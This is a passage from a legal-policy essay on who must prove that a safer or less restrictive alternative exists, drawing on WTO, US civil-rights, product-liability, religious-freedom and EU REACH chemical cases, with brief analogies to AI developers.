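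The ruling on negotiation matters for anyone who says that rivals leave them no choice. A critic may tell an AI developer to seek an agreement with its competitors before it builds something dangerous, but under the Appellate Body's reasoning, negotiating would not count as an alternative. That reasoning seems too quick, since even observers of a race can often estimate how likely talks are to succeed. Tribunals regularly estimate the effects of bans, which are uncertain too.

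The European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, proposed a long list of alternatives in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tires, which are used tires with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tires catch fire and breed mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria. The Europeans said Brazil could instead encourage retreading at home, enforce its ban on imported used tires, and improve its collection schemes. It could also bury old tires in landfills, stockpile them, burn them in cement kilns, or recycle the rubber.

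The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that none of these was an adequate alternative to the import ban. Landfills can leak toxic substances, stockpiles can catch fire, and incinerators can emit toxic chemicals. Recycling was too expensive to handle enough tires. Brazil was already encouraging retreading and running collection schemes, so the Appellate Body treated those measures as complements to the ban, not substitutes for it. Justice Breyer made a similar argument about filters in his *Ashcroft* dissent.

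Brazil also benefited from describing its aim as reducing the risks from waste tires "to the maximum extent possible". Few alternatives can match a ban by that standard, because nobody has to bury or burn a tire that never enters the country. The Appellate Body still held that an import ban must make a material contribution to its aim, and that a marginal one would not be enough even for a country that wanted the greatest possible reduction. But Brazil did not have to estimate how many fewer waste tires there would be, although the Appellate Body admitted that such estimates would have been very useful.

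The ban failed because of an exemption rather than the listed alternatives. Brazil had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR after a tribunal of that bloc ruled against Brazil. The Appellate Body held that the exemption had nothing to do with protecting health and even worked slightly against that goal, so Brazil was applying the ban in a discriminatory way.

### When the objector must prove the alternative

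An American worker who challenges a hiring test has to name an alternative and prove that it exists. US employment law forbids some practices that fall more heavily on one racial group or sex, an effect lawyers call disparate impact, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 sets out three steps for such a case. The worker must first prove that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

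The word "necessity" is a little misleading, because at the second step an employer has to show only that its test is useful for the job, not that nothing else would do. The worker bears the burdens of production and persuasion on whether an alternative exists.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how much evidence an alternative may need. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the city had to show a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have been liable if it had used the results. It therefore argued that there were better alternatives to its own exams. It suggested giving the oral exam more weight than the written one, or using assessment centers, where candidates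 act out situations from the job. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the city had no evidence that the different weighting would be an equally valid way to choose officers, and very little about assessment centers. An individual firefighter would probably find it even harder to prove an alternative than the city, which had commissioned the exams.

People injured by a badly designed product face a similar task. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is an influential summary of American law, produced by an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to prove that such an alternative was available. She does not have to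 build a prototype, and an expert can testify that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product. The Restatement leaves room for an exception to this requirement for a few products that are very dangerous and have little use. Many, but not all, state courts follow this approach.

California is the best-known exception. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a construction site when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. His expert said that the loader should have had outriggers, extendable legs that keep a machine from tipping over. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). It held that an injured person can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. He can also win by showing that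 the product's design caused his injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The court moved the burden to the manufacturer because manufacturers usually understand technical matters, such as the cost and feasibility of other designs, much better than the people they injure. Brian Schaffer's parents made much the same argument about their school district and lost, but Congress had already given them ways to learn what the district knew. An injured worker can demand documents in a lawsuit but may still have to pay an engineer to explain them.

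*Barker* does not require the manufacturer to disprove every alternative either. The jury weighs the feasibility and cost of a safer design among other factors, including how serious and how likely the danger is. A manufacturer could lose because its product is too dangerous for the good it does, even if nobody has described a better one.

### Searching for a fairer algorithm

The worker's task is harder still when the hiring test is a predictive algorithm, a program that learns from past records to score applicants for jobs or loans. A rejected applicant usually cannot see the program, its data, or the other versions the company tried. Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory versions wherever civil rights law applies.

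Black and her colleagues base their argument on what computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two programs can each make 200 mistakes about 1,000 applicants, but about different people. They are equally accurate, but one may reject many more women than the other. Black and her colleagues conclude that an equally accurate but less discriminatory version almost always exists, and that a company is unlikely to find it without looking. The company is also in a much better position to look, because it routinely trains and compares many versions.

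Her co-author Solon Barocas later agreed, in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), that a fairer version can almost always be identified in hindsight, for a fixed group of people whose outcomes are already known. It is harder to show that the same version will do better with next year's applicants, so a plaintiff who finds an alternative by studying old data has not quite proved that the company should have used it.

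The paper also shows that requiring a given level of accuracy limits how much a disparity can shrink. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay a loan. If the lender made no mistakes, it would approve 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each mistake can narrow the gap by at most one point. If the lender requires 95 percent accuracy, it can make at most 10 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so the gap cannot fall below 10 points.

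That is a proof of a negative. It covers every way of choosing among those applicants, including ways nobody has thought of, because it depends only on the numbers in each group and the definition of accuracy. But the proof works because someone has already decided what counts as an alternative. It does not cover a lender that offers smaller loans, which more people might be able to repay.

Within those limits, finding the least discriminatory version is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Laufer and his colleagues add that simple strategies that need little computation are often very good at finding fairer versions in practice. A company therefore has little excuse for not searching. If it searches and finds nothing, that is evidence that a better version would be hard to find, especially if it looked widely, but it doesn't prove that no better version exists.

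The federal government has meanwhile retreated from disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, decided to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue their employers under the 1991 Act, but they have lost much of the help of an agency that could investigate an employer and demand its records. That help matters a great deal to a worker who has to prove that a better algorithm was available.

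### If nobody has looked

These rules differ most when neither side has studied the alternatives. In the EU, the government may lose for that reason alone. Austria banned some trucks from a motorway to reduce air pollution, and the European Court of Justice ruled against it. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *ECJ Trade and Environment* (2006), the court said Austria should have carefully examined less restrictive measures before adopting something as radical as a traffic ban, and rejected them only if they were clearly inadequate. Austria also had to make sure that the railways had room for the freight it wanted to move off the road. The contrast with Italy's ban on motorcycle trailers may mean that the duty to look for alternatives grows with the disruption a measure causes, since a ban on trucks affects far more trade.

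American religious-freedom cases are less clear. The Utah court wrote that the government must show that it has explored other means and found them inadequate. The Tenth Circuit's two-part burden does not separately require the government to have looked for alternatives beforehand. In the feather case, the government gathered much of its evidence after the 2002 appeal, years after it had prosecuted Wilgus, and still won. A government can therefore start looking when someone sues. After *Ramirez*, ignoring an obvious alternative would be risky, but an alternative that nobody has thought of does not weaken the government's case.

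In WTO disputes, the defending country benefits when the complaining country names no alternative. In Antigua's gambling case against the United States, the panel required the United States to explore and exhaust the alternatives before restricting trade, but the Appellate Body removed that requirement. Once the United States had made its initial case that the restrictions were necessary, Antigua's failure to name a workable alternative was enough to decide the question in the United States' favor.

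Under the 1991 Act, an employer that has never looked for a fairer test may be better off than one that has. If a company finds a fairer test and doesn't adopt it, its files may contain evidence that a worker could use in a lawsuit. The duty that Black and her colleagues propose would remove much of the advantage of not looking. *Barker* already does so for manufacturers in California. A company that never worked out what outriggers would cost has little to tell the jury about them, and it loses if the jury cannot decide whether the design was worth the risk.

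## What evidence has met the burden, and what has not

A party that bears the burden of proof can win even when nobody knows much about the danger or how to control it. Maine did so in a Supreme Court case about minnows, *Maine v. Taylor* (1986).

### Baitfish that nobody could inspect

Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business in Maine, ordered 158,000 live golden shiners, a type of minnow, from outside the state. Maine banned imports of live baitfish, and federal law makes it a crime to move fish across state lines in violation of state law. Officials intercepted the shipment and a federal grand jury indicted Taylor, who argued that Maine's ban was unconstitutional.

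His argument was about trade. The Constitution's Commerce Clause limits the barriers states can raise against goods from other states. A state that openly discriminates against those goods must show that its law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no available nondiscriminatory measure would serve that purpose equally well. This test is close to the least-restrictive-alternative test in speech and religion cases, but it protects the movement of goods rather than an individual right, and the state's purpose need not be compelling.

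Three scientists testified for the prosecution that three types of parasites common in baitfish elsewhere could infect Maine's wild fish, and that other species hidden in a shipment might eat native fish or compete with them. Inspectors could not realistically look through a shipment with about 70 fish to the pound, and testing a fish for parasites meant killing it. Scientists had worked out how to certify a whole shipment of salmon or trout by testing a sample, but there was no accepted method for baitfish. Taylor's expert replied that the parasites did not significantly threaten wild fish, and that no one had developed a test for baitfish because it wasn't needed.

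The trial judge ruled for Maine. An appeals court reversed, partly because it could not see why Maine inspected other freshwater fish but refused to inspect minnows. The Supreme Court then restored the trial judge's ruling by eight votes to one.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, treated the existence of a test as a question of fact, and even Taylor's expert agreed that there wasn't one. Taylor argued instead that scientists could easily develop a test. His expert had said that specialists would just have to "get together and do it", but gave no estimate of the time or cost. A prosecution witness had said that the tests for salmon and trout took years of heavily funded research. Blackmun held that the "abstract possibility" of a test did not make it an available alternative. A state must make reasonable efforts to avoid restricting trade, but it does not have to develop "new and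 unproven means of protection at an uncertain cost". If Taylor or other dealers developed a test, Maine might no longer be able to justify its ban.

Maine did not have to prove that the parasites would do serious harm either. Blackmun accepted that the danger might turn out to be negligible, but he agreed with the trial judge that a state need not wait for scientific consensus when the damage could be irreversible.

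The Court generously gave Maine the benefit of the doubt about both the danger and the alternatives, although Maine bore the burden of proof on both. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that golden shiners were already thriving in Maine and supported a local industry, and he wanted a rigorous justification for shutting out competitors. The trial judge had also not resolved whether one alternative would work. Taylor's expert said that professional farmers keep other species out by raising baitfish in freshly drained ponds, but a prosecution witness doubted that this would work completely. Justice Blackmun did not settle the disagreement because he thought the parasites were reason enough for the ban.

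Blackmun's treatment of untested alternatives is hard to reconcile with *Playboy*, in which the government lost because nobody knew how well a better-publicized blocking option would work. But cable companies could already block a channel on request, whereas Maine would have had to pay for research that might fail. The Court also gives speech more protection than the sale of minnows. An AI developer could borrow only part of Blackmun's reasoning, because Maine cited uncertainty as a reason to keep a possible danger out, and the developer would be citing it as a reason to create one.

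### Half-inch beards

Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, believed his faith forbade him to trim his beard, but offered to keep it to half an inch. The prison system allowed only a neat mustache, or a quarter-inch beard for prisoners with certain skin conditions. Holt sued under the same federal statute as the death row prisoner in *Ramirez*.

Two prison officials testified that a prisoner could hide contraband in a half-inch beard, but neither could point to anyone who had done so, in Arkansas or elsewhere. The warden added that a prisoner could change his appearance by shaving. Holt had a short beard at the hearing, and the magistrate judge called it "almost preposterous" to think he could hide anything in it. The judge still recommended ruling for the prison, out of deference to the officials, and two higher courts agreed.

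In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling for the prison. Justice Alito wrote that guards who already searched hair and clothing could search a short beard, or have the prisoner run a comb through it. The prison could photograph Holt with and without his beard to prevent disguises, and Arkansas policy already called for new photographs when a prisoner's appearance changed. The state's lawyer suggested that a prisoner working in the fields might shave, swap identity cards with someone else and get into a restricted area. Alito answered that the prison allowed mustaches, which a prisoner could shave off just as quickly.

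Arkansas also had to explain why it could not do what most other prisons did. The federal government and the vast majority of states allowed half-inch beards, at least for religious reasons. Alito wrote that when so many prisons allow something, a prison must give persuasive reasons for taking a different course, and Arkansas gave none. He did not require a prison to relax a rule as soon as a few others do.

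Maine had been even more unusual, since it was apparently the only state with a flat ban on importing live baitfish. Its witnesses explained this by testifying that the state's lakes were exceptionally clean, that they had originally held delicate communities of just a few species, and that no other state had real fishing for landlocked salmon. A party whose restriction is an exception has to identify a relevant difference, although being the exception does not prove that the restriction is unnecessary.

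### A sweat lodge in Wyoming

Andrew Yellowbear, a member of the Northern Arapaho Tribe, was serving a long sentence in Wyoming for murdering his daughter. His prison had a sweat lodge, which he considered necessary for spiritual purification. The lodge was in the main yard, but he lived in a protective unit because other prisoners had threatened him. Officials would have had to lock down much of the prison to escort him there safely, so they refused him any access.

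In *Yellowbear v. Lampert* (2014), Judge Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Tenth Circuit, ruled against the prison. The prison had called the cost of the lockdowns "unduly burdensome" without estimating it or explaining its effect on the budget. It had also warned that other prisoners would make similar requests, which Gorsuch called "milquetoast musing", but it had no evidence that anyone else in special housing wanted to use the lodge.

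On appeal, the prison's lawyers also argued that hot coals and fire made sweat lodges inherently dangerous in a prison. Gorsuch found nothing in the evidence to support this. Nobody had reported any trouble with the existing lodge, and officials had considered building a second one in the protective unit but rejected the idea for other reasons.

Yellowbear and other prisoners swore that the prison already held lockdowns every day, sometimes every hour, to take people from special units to places such as the medical wing. The prison did not respond. Gorsuch could imagine good answers, but the prison had to supply them. For example, medical lockdowns might already have stretched the staff to the limit, or a visit to the lodge might have taken longer and needed more guards.

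Yellowbear had also proposed holding his ceremonies early in the morning, before other prisoners entered the yard. The prison seemed to say that it had considered and rejected this idea. Gorsuch replied that the prison had to show the idea would not work, and that having considered it was not enough. Yellowbear's refusal of a transfer to a prison in another state was also irrelevant, because his reasons for refusing had no bearing on whether his own proposal would work.

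The ruling sent the case back without giving Yellowbear access to the lodge. Because the trial judge had decided for the prison without a trial, Gorsuch had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Yellowbear. He also acknowledged that the prison might have a stronger case if Yellowbear later wanted frequent visits that cost much more.

### What makes a justification convincing

Judges in these cases looked at what others in the same position do, whether anyone had measured the effects, when the restricting party first gave its reasons, and whether it acted as though it believed them. None of these signs is conclusive, and each has a sensible exception.

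Measurements are most useful when the restriction or the danger has existed for some time. *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska, 2026) discusses a 2020 case in which Oklahoma City had banned people from standing on many of its road medians, where some held signs or asked for money. The city said the ban was for safety, but it gave no examples of anyone being hurt on a median and had not seriously considered limiting the ban to the most dangerous medians or the busiest hours. A city with years of traffic records can fairly be expected to produce some figures. Maine could not have measured the damage from parasites without risking it, so its experts' predictions carried more weight.

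Timing matters less than one might expect. Justice Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion in *Holt* that officials do not have to prove they considered less restrictive alternatives at any particular time, and she cited *Wilgus* for the rule that they need not refute every conceivable one. The objection to the Wyoming prison's late argument about fire was that the prison's officials had never made it and the prison's experience contradicted it.

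A statement made long after a law was passed can cast doubt on the state's reason for it. In 1981, Maine's fisheries department asked why the state should spend its money in Arkansas when it could develop its own bait industry. The appeals court thought this hinted that the ban was really meant to protect local businesses. Blackmun was not persuaded, because the passage was only three sentences near the end of a 2,000-word statement, written more than twenty years after the state first passed the ban. He also accepted the explanation that the department was answering a complaint about bait shortages.

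Inconsistency is often the strongest evidence against a claim of necessity, because it comes from the restricting party's own conduct. Arkansas barred a prisoner from growing a half-inch beard because he could hide something in it, but let him grow longer hair on his head. Yet an exception can have a good reason. Gorsuch gave the example of a law that punishes hunting eagles more strictly than killing them by accident. It is far harder to stop power lines across much of the West from electrocuting eagles than to refrain from hunting them.

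Gorsuch also saw a danger in holding every past concession against the party that made it. If a prison that once opened a sweat lodge could never close it, other prisons would be reluctant to open one. A court that wants parties to try less restrictive measures has to let them report when one fails.

### How often governments succeed

Three researchers have counted how governments fare in federal court when they have to justify a restriction. Their results look contradictory.

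James Ryan's 1992 study covered religious-freedom cases in the federal appeals courts between 1980 and 1990. The courts heard 97 cases under the compelling-interest test and rejected 85 of the claims, according to a Vox article excerpted by the University of Virginia. Winkler collected every published federal decision that applied strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003, a total of 12 Supreme Court rulings and 447 final lower-court rulings. Valeska found that challengers won 173 of 434 appeals from 2006 to 2025 in which judges applied intermediate scrutiny to First Amendment claims.

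| Study | Period | Courts | Test | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan | 1980–1990 | Federal appeals courts, religion cases | Compelling interest | 88% |
| Winkler | 1990–2003 | All federal courts, all rights | Strict scrutiny | 30% |
| Valeska | 2006–2025 | Federal appeals courts, First Amendment cases | Intermediate scrutiny | 60% |

The table covers different tests and different rights, so it doesn't show that judges became tougher and then more lenient. Winkler found that 59 percent of burdens on religious liberty survived strict scrutiny, compared with 22 percent of restrictions on speech. Governments defending burdens on religion under strict scrutiny, supposedly the harsher test, therefore succeeded about as often as the governments Valeska studied did under the easier one.

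The type of law matters too. In the religion cases Winkler studied, courts routinely upheld general laws that happened to burden a religious practice, but they always struck down laws that deliberately discriminated against a religion. Courts upheld nearly half of the federal laws they reviewed and almost none of the local ones.

The studies also differ in what they count as a win. Valeska counted any relief on an intermediate-scrutiny claim as a win for the challenger, and included appeals over preliminary injunctions. Winkler counted only final rulings from the lower courts. A religious claim can fail before the government has to prove anything if the judge finds no real burden on the claimant's faith, so courts may have decided some of the 85 defeats in Ryan's study without considering alternatives.

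These rates are an unreliable measure of how hard the burden is to meet, because governments respond to the test. If they expect judges to demand evidence, they may collect more of it and write narrower laws, and challengers will then win less often even though the test is just as strict. Valeska suggests this may be one reason challengers won 43 percent of appeals in the first decade of the study and 36 percent in the second, but concedes that the win rates cannot prove it. The figures show that governments sometimes succeed under every version of the test, but not how often a government with good evidence would lose.

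### Predictions about national security

In *Paxton*, Justice Thomas called strict scrutiny nearly always fatal and allowed one exception, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law bans material support, including training and expert advice, for foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the ban 6–3.

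The blog post *Humanitarian Law Project and deference to the political branches in foreign affairs* (2010) points out that Chief Justice Roberts's opinion first gives the majority's own reasons for thinking that speech can amount to material support. One was that such help lends legitimacy to terrorist groups. Roberts then held that the factual judgments of Congress and the executive branch also deserved deference. He recalled an earlier remark, quoted by Blackman (2010) in *The First Amendment and National Security in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, that most judges do not "begin the day with briefings that may describe new and serious threats". According to Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations*, deference was due even without an extensive record of concrete evidence.

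Justice Breyer, dissenting, accepted that fighting terrorism was vital but wanted specific evidence that advice on peaceful negotiation would harm national security, "rather than general assertion" (quoted by EBSCO). *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), another post on the same blog, explains his narrower objection that nothing showed Congress had made a judgment about these particular activities. Congress might well have concluded that training helps terrorists without considering lessons in peaceful dispute resolution.

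There is a good case for some deference. Officials may have secret information that they cannot safely reveal in court, and they usually know more than judges about foreign armed groups. They may also be unable to prove that an attack is coming until it happens. If a government had to wait for that proof, it could not act in the very cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Justice Blackmun made a similar point about Maine's baitfish in Maine v. Taylor.

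But a judge who defers to a prediction only because the government made it has not required the government to prove anything. Secrecy makes this worse, since outsiders can't tell strong evidence that officials must withhold from weak evidence that they would rather not show. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate a threat, because the public will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent but may never learn about a restriction that achieved nothing. Gorsuch accepted that deference to prison officials might tip a close case in their favor, but he would not let them establish a compelling interest "by fiat".

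Sotomayor's opinion in *Holt* offers a reasonable compromise. She would defer to officials who give a plausible explanation and support it with the evidence reasonably available to them. This standard allows for uncertainty without excusing a party that could have gathered evidence and did not.

It also helps to separate predictions about a danger from claims about alternatives, as Valeska does in criticizing *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In that case, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law requiring the video app TikTok to separate from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, or stop operating in the United States. The government feared that China would obtain data on the app's 170 million American users, although the Court acknowledged no evidence that China had yet used ByteDance to do so. TikTok proposed alternatives, including storing the data in the United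 States under independent audits and government oversight. Valeska accepts that Congress deserves some latitude in judging the risk from China, but argues that the government should still have had to explain why these measures would not reduce that risk enough.

The executive branch then put off enforcing the law for more than a year. Valeska notes that diplomacy may have been the reason. Still, the delay casts some doubt on the claim that only an immediate and complete break with ByteDance would be enough. The justices could not have known about the delay when they ruled, which is a reason to revisit such claims later.

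### Alternatives that work slightly less well

Under the usual form of the test, a restriction survives if every less restrictive measure would be less effective. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007), Richard Fallon argued that this is too simple when a restriction would only reduce a risk. A less restrictive measure will usually be a little less effective, so the restricting party could defend almost any harsh measure by pointing to a small advantage.

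Fallon illustrated the problem with the wartime order that excluded about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast of the United States. The military said the order was needed to prevent sabotage. Suppose, probably contrary to fact, that it prevented one act of sabotage and no other practical measure would have done so. The order would then have been necessary in the narrow sense that nothing else worked as well, even though it removed many thousands of blameless people from their homes.

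Fallon argued that judges should ask whether the extra reduction in risk justifies the extra harm to people's rights. This resembles the final stage of proportionality review in Canada and elsewhere. Fallon thought American judges could hardly avoid such weighing in cases about risk, although they seldom admitted it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a terrorist attack this year is 10 in 10,000. Detaining thousands of people from a suspected group would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, and searching more luggage would reduce it to 2 in 10,000. The searches are less effective, so they would not count as an alternative if alternatives had to work equally well. On Fallon's approach, the judge asks whether the difference of 1 in 10,000 justifies detaining people instead of searching bags. If *p* is the difference in probability and *L* is the loss from an attack, the expected benefit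 of choosing detention is *p* × *L*. For an attack that would kill 3,000 people, that is 0.3 lives, which seems a poor reason to lock up thousands. For one that would kill 3 million, it is 300 lives, and the answer is less obvious.

Fallon recognized this difficulty. A marginal difference between two measures can decide whether a catastrophe happens, so his approach can favor a government's measure over a gentler one. Breyer used similar reasoning to defend COPA.

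One objection to weighing is that it gives judges a great deal of freedom. By Fallon's account, American courts adopted strict scrutiny in the 1960s partly to avoid loose balancing of rights against public benefits. But he argues that strict scrutiny never constrained judges as much as it seemed to, because they were using at least three versions of it. One allows restrictions only to prevent something close to a catastrophe, another looks for improper motives, and the third is a balancing test that slightly favors the right being restricted.

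Fallon has the better argument about risks, but his approach requires more evidence than the usual test. The judge needs to know roughly how much better one measure works than another, not just which works better. In the COPA case, the commission rated filters above age checks but did not show how much better they worked.

The same problem arises with AI. If a safer alternative had to be equally effective to count against a claim of necessity, a developer could meet its burden by proving that its own plan would work slightly better, no matter how much danger it added.

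## Laws that make a private party show there was no safer alternative

In the cases so far, most of the parties that had to rule out alternatives were governments, but private companies sometimes carry the same burden. Under *Barker*, a manufacturer may have to justify a product's design after someone is hurt. Other laws require a company to show, before it acts, that no safer alternative would work. The European Union has such a rule for its most dangerous chemicals.

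### Lead in yellow paint

Under the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), companies need the European Commission's permission to use or sell certain listed substances, many of which cause cancer or harm reproduction. A company can get permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. If it can't, for instance because scientists cannot identify a safe dose, Article 60(4) requires it to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

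On the first route, the company must prove safety. Only if it cannot do so must it take the second route and prove, among other things, that the chemical is necessary. It fails on that route if something safer would do the job, however useful the chemical is.

In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), manufacturers used them widely, for example on steel bridges, warning signs and roads, because they are bright and durable. They are also carcinogenic and toxic to reproduction.

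When the European Chemicals Agency invited public comments, rival paint producers and their customers replied that safer pigments were already on sale for the same uses, and one member state had banned lead chromates in road markings 20 years earlier. The agency's economic committee still concluded that there were no suitable alternatives. Twenty-three member states voted to approve the application and three voted against. In September 2016, the Commission authorized all six uses DCC Maastricht had asked for.

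The authorization covered the pigments only where nothing else could achieve the necessary performance, and it required the company's customers to send the agency detailed proof by June 2017 that they needed the pigments. Sweden, which had voted against the authorization, sued. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, annulled the authorization in March 2019. It held that an applicant has not met its burden of proof, and cannot have an authorization, if uncertainties remain about whether alternatives are available.

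The Commission appealed. It accepted that the applicant bears the burden of proof but argued that the General Court had made it impossible to meet, because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in February 2021, finding that the General Court had not demanded absolute certainty. The Commission may authorize a substance if the remaining uncertainties are negligible and it has examined enough reliable information in detail. This standard is still demanding. Maine was able to keep its ban on baitfish even though its own experts could not say how dangerous the parasites were, but in that case doubt favored the party keeping a hazard out.

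The judges also found that limiting the pigments to cases where they were necessary merely repeated what the law already required. They said the Commission's request that customers provide proof afterward showed that it did not know whether alternatives existed when it made its decision.

The Commission also argued that the alternatives on the market did not perform quite as well, and that it had chosen to accept no loss of performance. The court replied that such a threshold would be unlawful, because it would prevent companies from replacing dangerous substances and so defeat much of the purpose of REACH. Under REACH, a yellow paint that fades somewhat sooner may still count as an alternative to one containing lead. Fallon raised the same problem about rights, since a gentler measure is usually a little less effective than a harsh one.

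The European Commission then had to decide the application again. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) rejected the conclusion of the Commission's own experts about alternatives. Companies in some member states had successfully replaced these pigments decades earlier, and DCC Maastricht had not properly explained why others could not. The Commission found major uncertainties that the company's data could not resolve. That was enough for a refusal, even though the Commission did not find that a suitable alternative definitely existed for every use. It did not need to consider whether the pigments' benefits outweighed their risks.

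REACH deals fairly well with the problem of who names the alternatives, as long as a competitor has a safer product to sell, because the public consultation gives that competitor a reason to name it. Anne-Marie Vass of the Swedish Chemicals Agency, quoted in the agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), said that it should pay to be in the lead in replacing hazardous substances.

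### When an alternative exists but the applicant cannot use it

After the 2019 ruling, the Commission had to ask whether a suitable alternative was "available in general", meaning anywhere in the EU for the use in question, and whether the applicant and its customers could adopt it. It had to ask both because a safer pigment, for example, might work for most paint companies but require equipment that one small company can't afford.

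According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), an alternative is "available in general" only if it is safer than the listed substance, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and available in sufficient quantities. It must also be ready to use by the date the ban takes effect or, for a late application, by the date of the Commission's decision. An alternative that works only in a laboratory does not count, even if the research is well advanced. Justice Blackmun took a similar view of an inspection method for baitfish that nobody had yet developed.

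If an alternative is available in general but the applicant cannot feasibly use it, the applicant must submit a substitution plan, which commits it to replacing the substance and sets out a list of actions and a timetable. The plan may include research to make the alternative workable. The table applies only where the applicant has already shown that the benefits outweigh the risk.

| What the evidence on alternatives shows | Result |
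|---|---|
| No suitable alternative is available in the EU | Authorization possible without a substitution plan |
| One is available, but not feasible for the applicant or its customers | Authorization possible with a substitution plan |
| One is available and feasible for the applicant | Refusal |
| More than negligible doubt remains about whether one is available | Refusal |

The substitution plan in the second row is a sensible compromise. It lets a company that cannot switch yet keep using the substance for a while, but requires the company to work toward doing without it. A court that can only allow or forbid an activity has to choose between ruining such a company and letting it carry on indefinitely.

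### How the rule works in 2026

The burden has been lighter in practice than the law requires. After the 2021 judgment, the campaign group IPEN complained that the Commission had rejected almost none of nearly 200 applications, even where companies' evidence had significant problems.

Delay also helps applicants, because a company that applies by the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving its experts' opinions, but it took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of June 2025. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, could not rule out that some companies were submitting incomplete applications to gain time. She recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss any application without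 enough information. The Commission objected that its expert committees had supported almost every application, so refusals might lead to lawsuits.

A burden of proof does little to protect anyone if the applicant may carry on while awaiting a decision. A successful lawsuit against an authorization can even loosen the restrictions on a chemical. If the Court of Justice had only annulled the lead chromate authorization, DCC Maastricht could have kept selling the pigments while it waited for a new decision, without the annual limits of 2,100 tonnes of yellow and 900 tonnes of red. The court therefore kept the unlawful authorization in force until the Commission replaced it. In a later case about chromium trioxide, which companies use for chrome plating, the court kept another annulled authorization in force for only a year. The Commission missed that deadline. The European Commission's *European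 Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) acknowledges that from April 2024 the companies concerned could continue using the chemical without the conditions in the old authorization.

The chromium judgment made the burden stricter. An applicant must now justify why it needs each function of the chemical and that level of performance. If it says that customers would reject a substitute, it needs strong evidence that it tried to persuade them. The Commission found that 12 pending applications fell short, mostly on these points, and asked for more information instead of refusing them.

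Industry complains that the system is slow and unpredictable. Cefic's *Action 3* (2025), a paper by the European chemical industry's trade association, says the Commission had to decide more than 90 applications in 2024, compared with 9 in 2016, and that the uncertainty makes it hard for companies to plan investments. Cefic wants authorities to require authorization in fewer cases, exempt more uses where companies adequately control the risks, and allow for the time it takes to develop alternatives. The complaint about delay is fair, and the Ombudsman made it too. But many of the delays come from the volume of applications and the Commission's own procedures, and would not disappear if the government had to prove that alternatives existed.

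The Commission also told the Ombudsman that the system was too burdensome and that the Commission was becoming more cautious about adding substances to the list. It increasingly prefers restrictions, under which the authorities identify an unacceptable risk and then limit or ban a chemical. According to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, a planned restriction would replace authorization for most of the listed chromium compounds, though not lead chromates, no earlier than late 2027 or early 2028. The authorities would then take back much of the work of justifying decisions about the compounds covered by the restriction.

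Article 60(4) remains in force for now. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission abandoned its plan for a full revision of REACH on April 27, 2026, and no longer appears to be considering changes to the authorization procedure. Two days later, the Commission let a French company use chromium trioxide until July 2030 to prepare small plastic items for the cosmetics industry. It did so because the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternatives exist, according to the official summary (European Commission, 2026).

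### A shopping mall in a swamp

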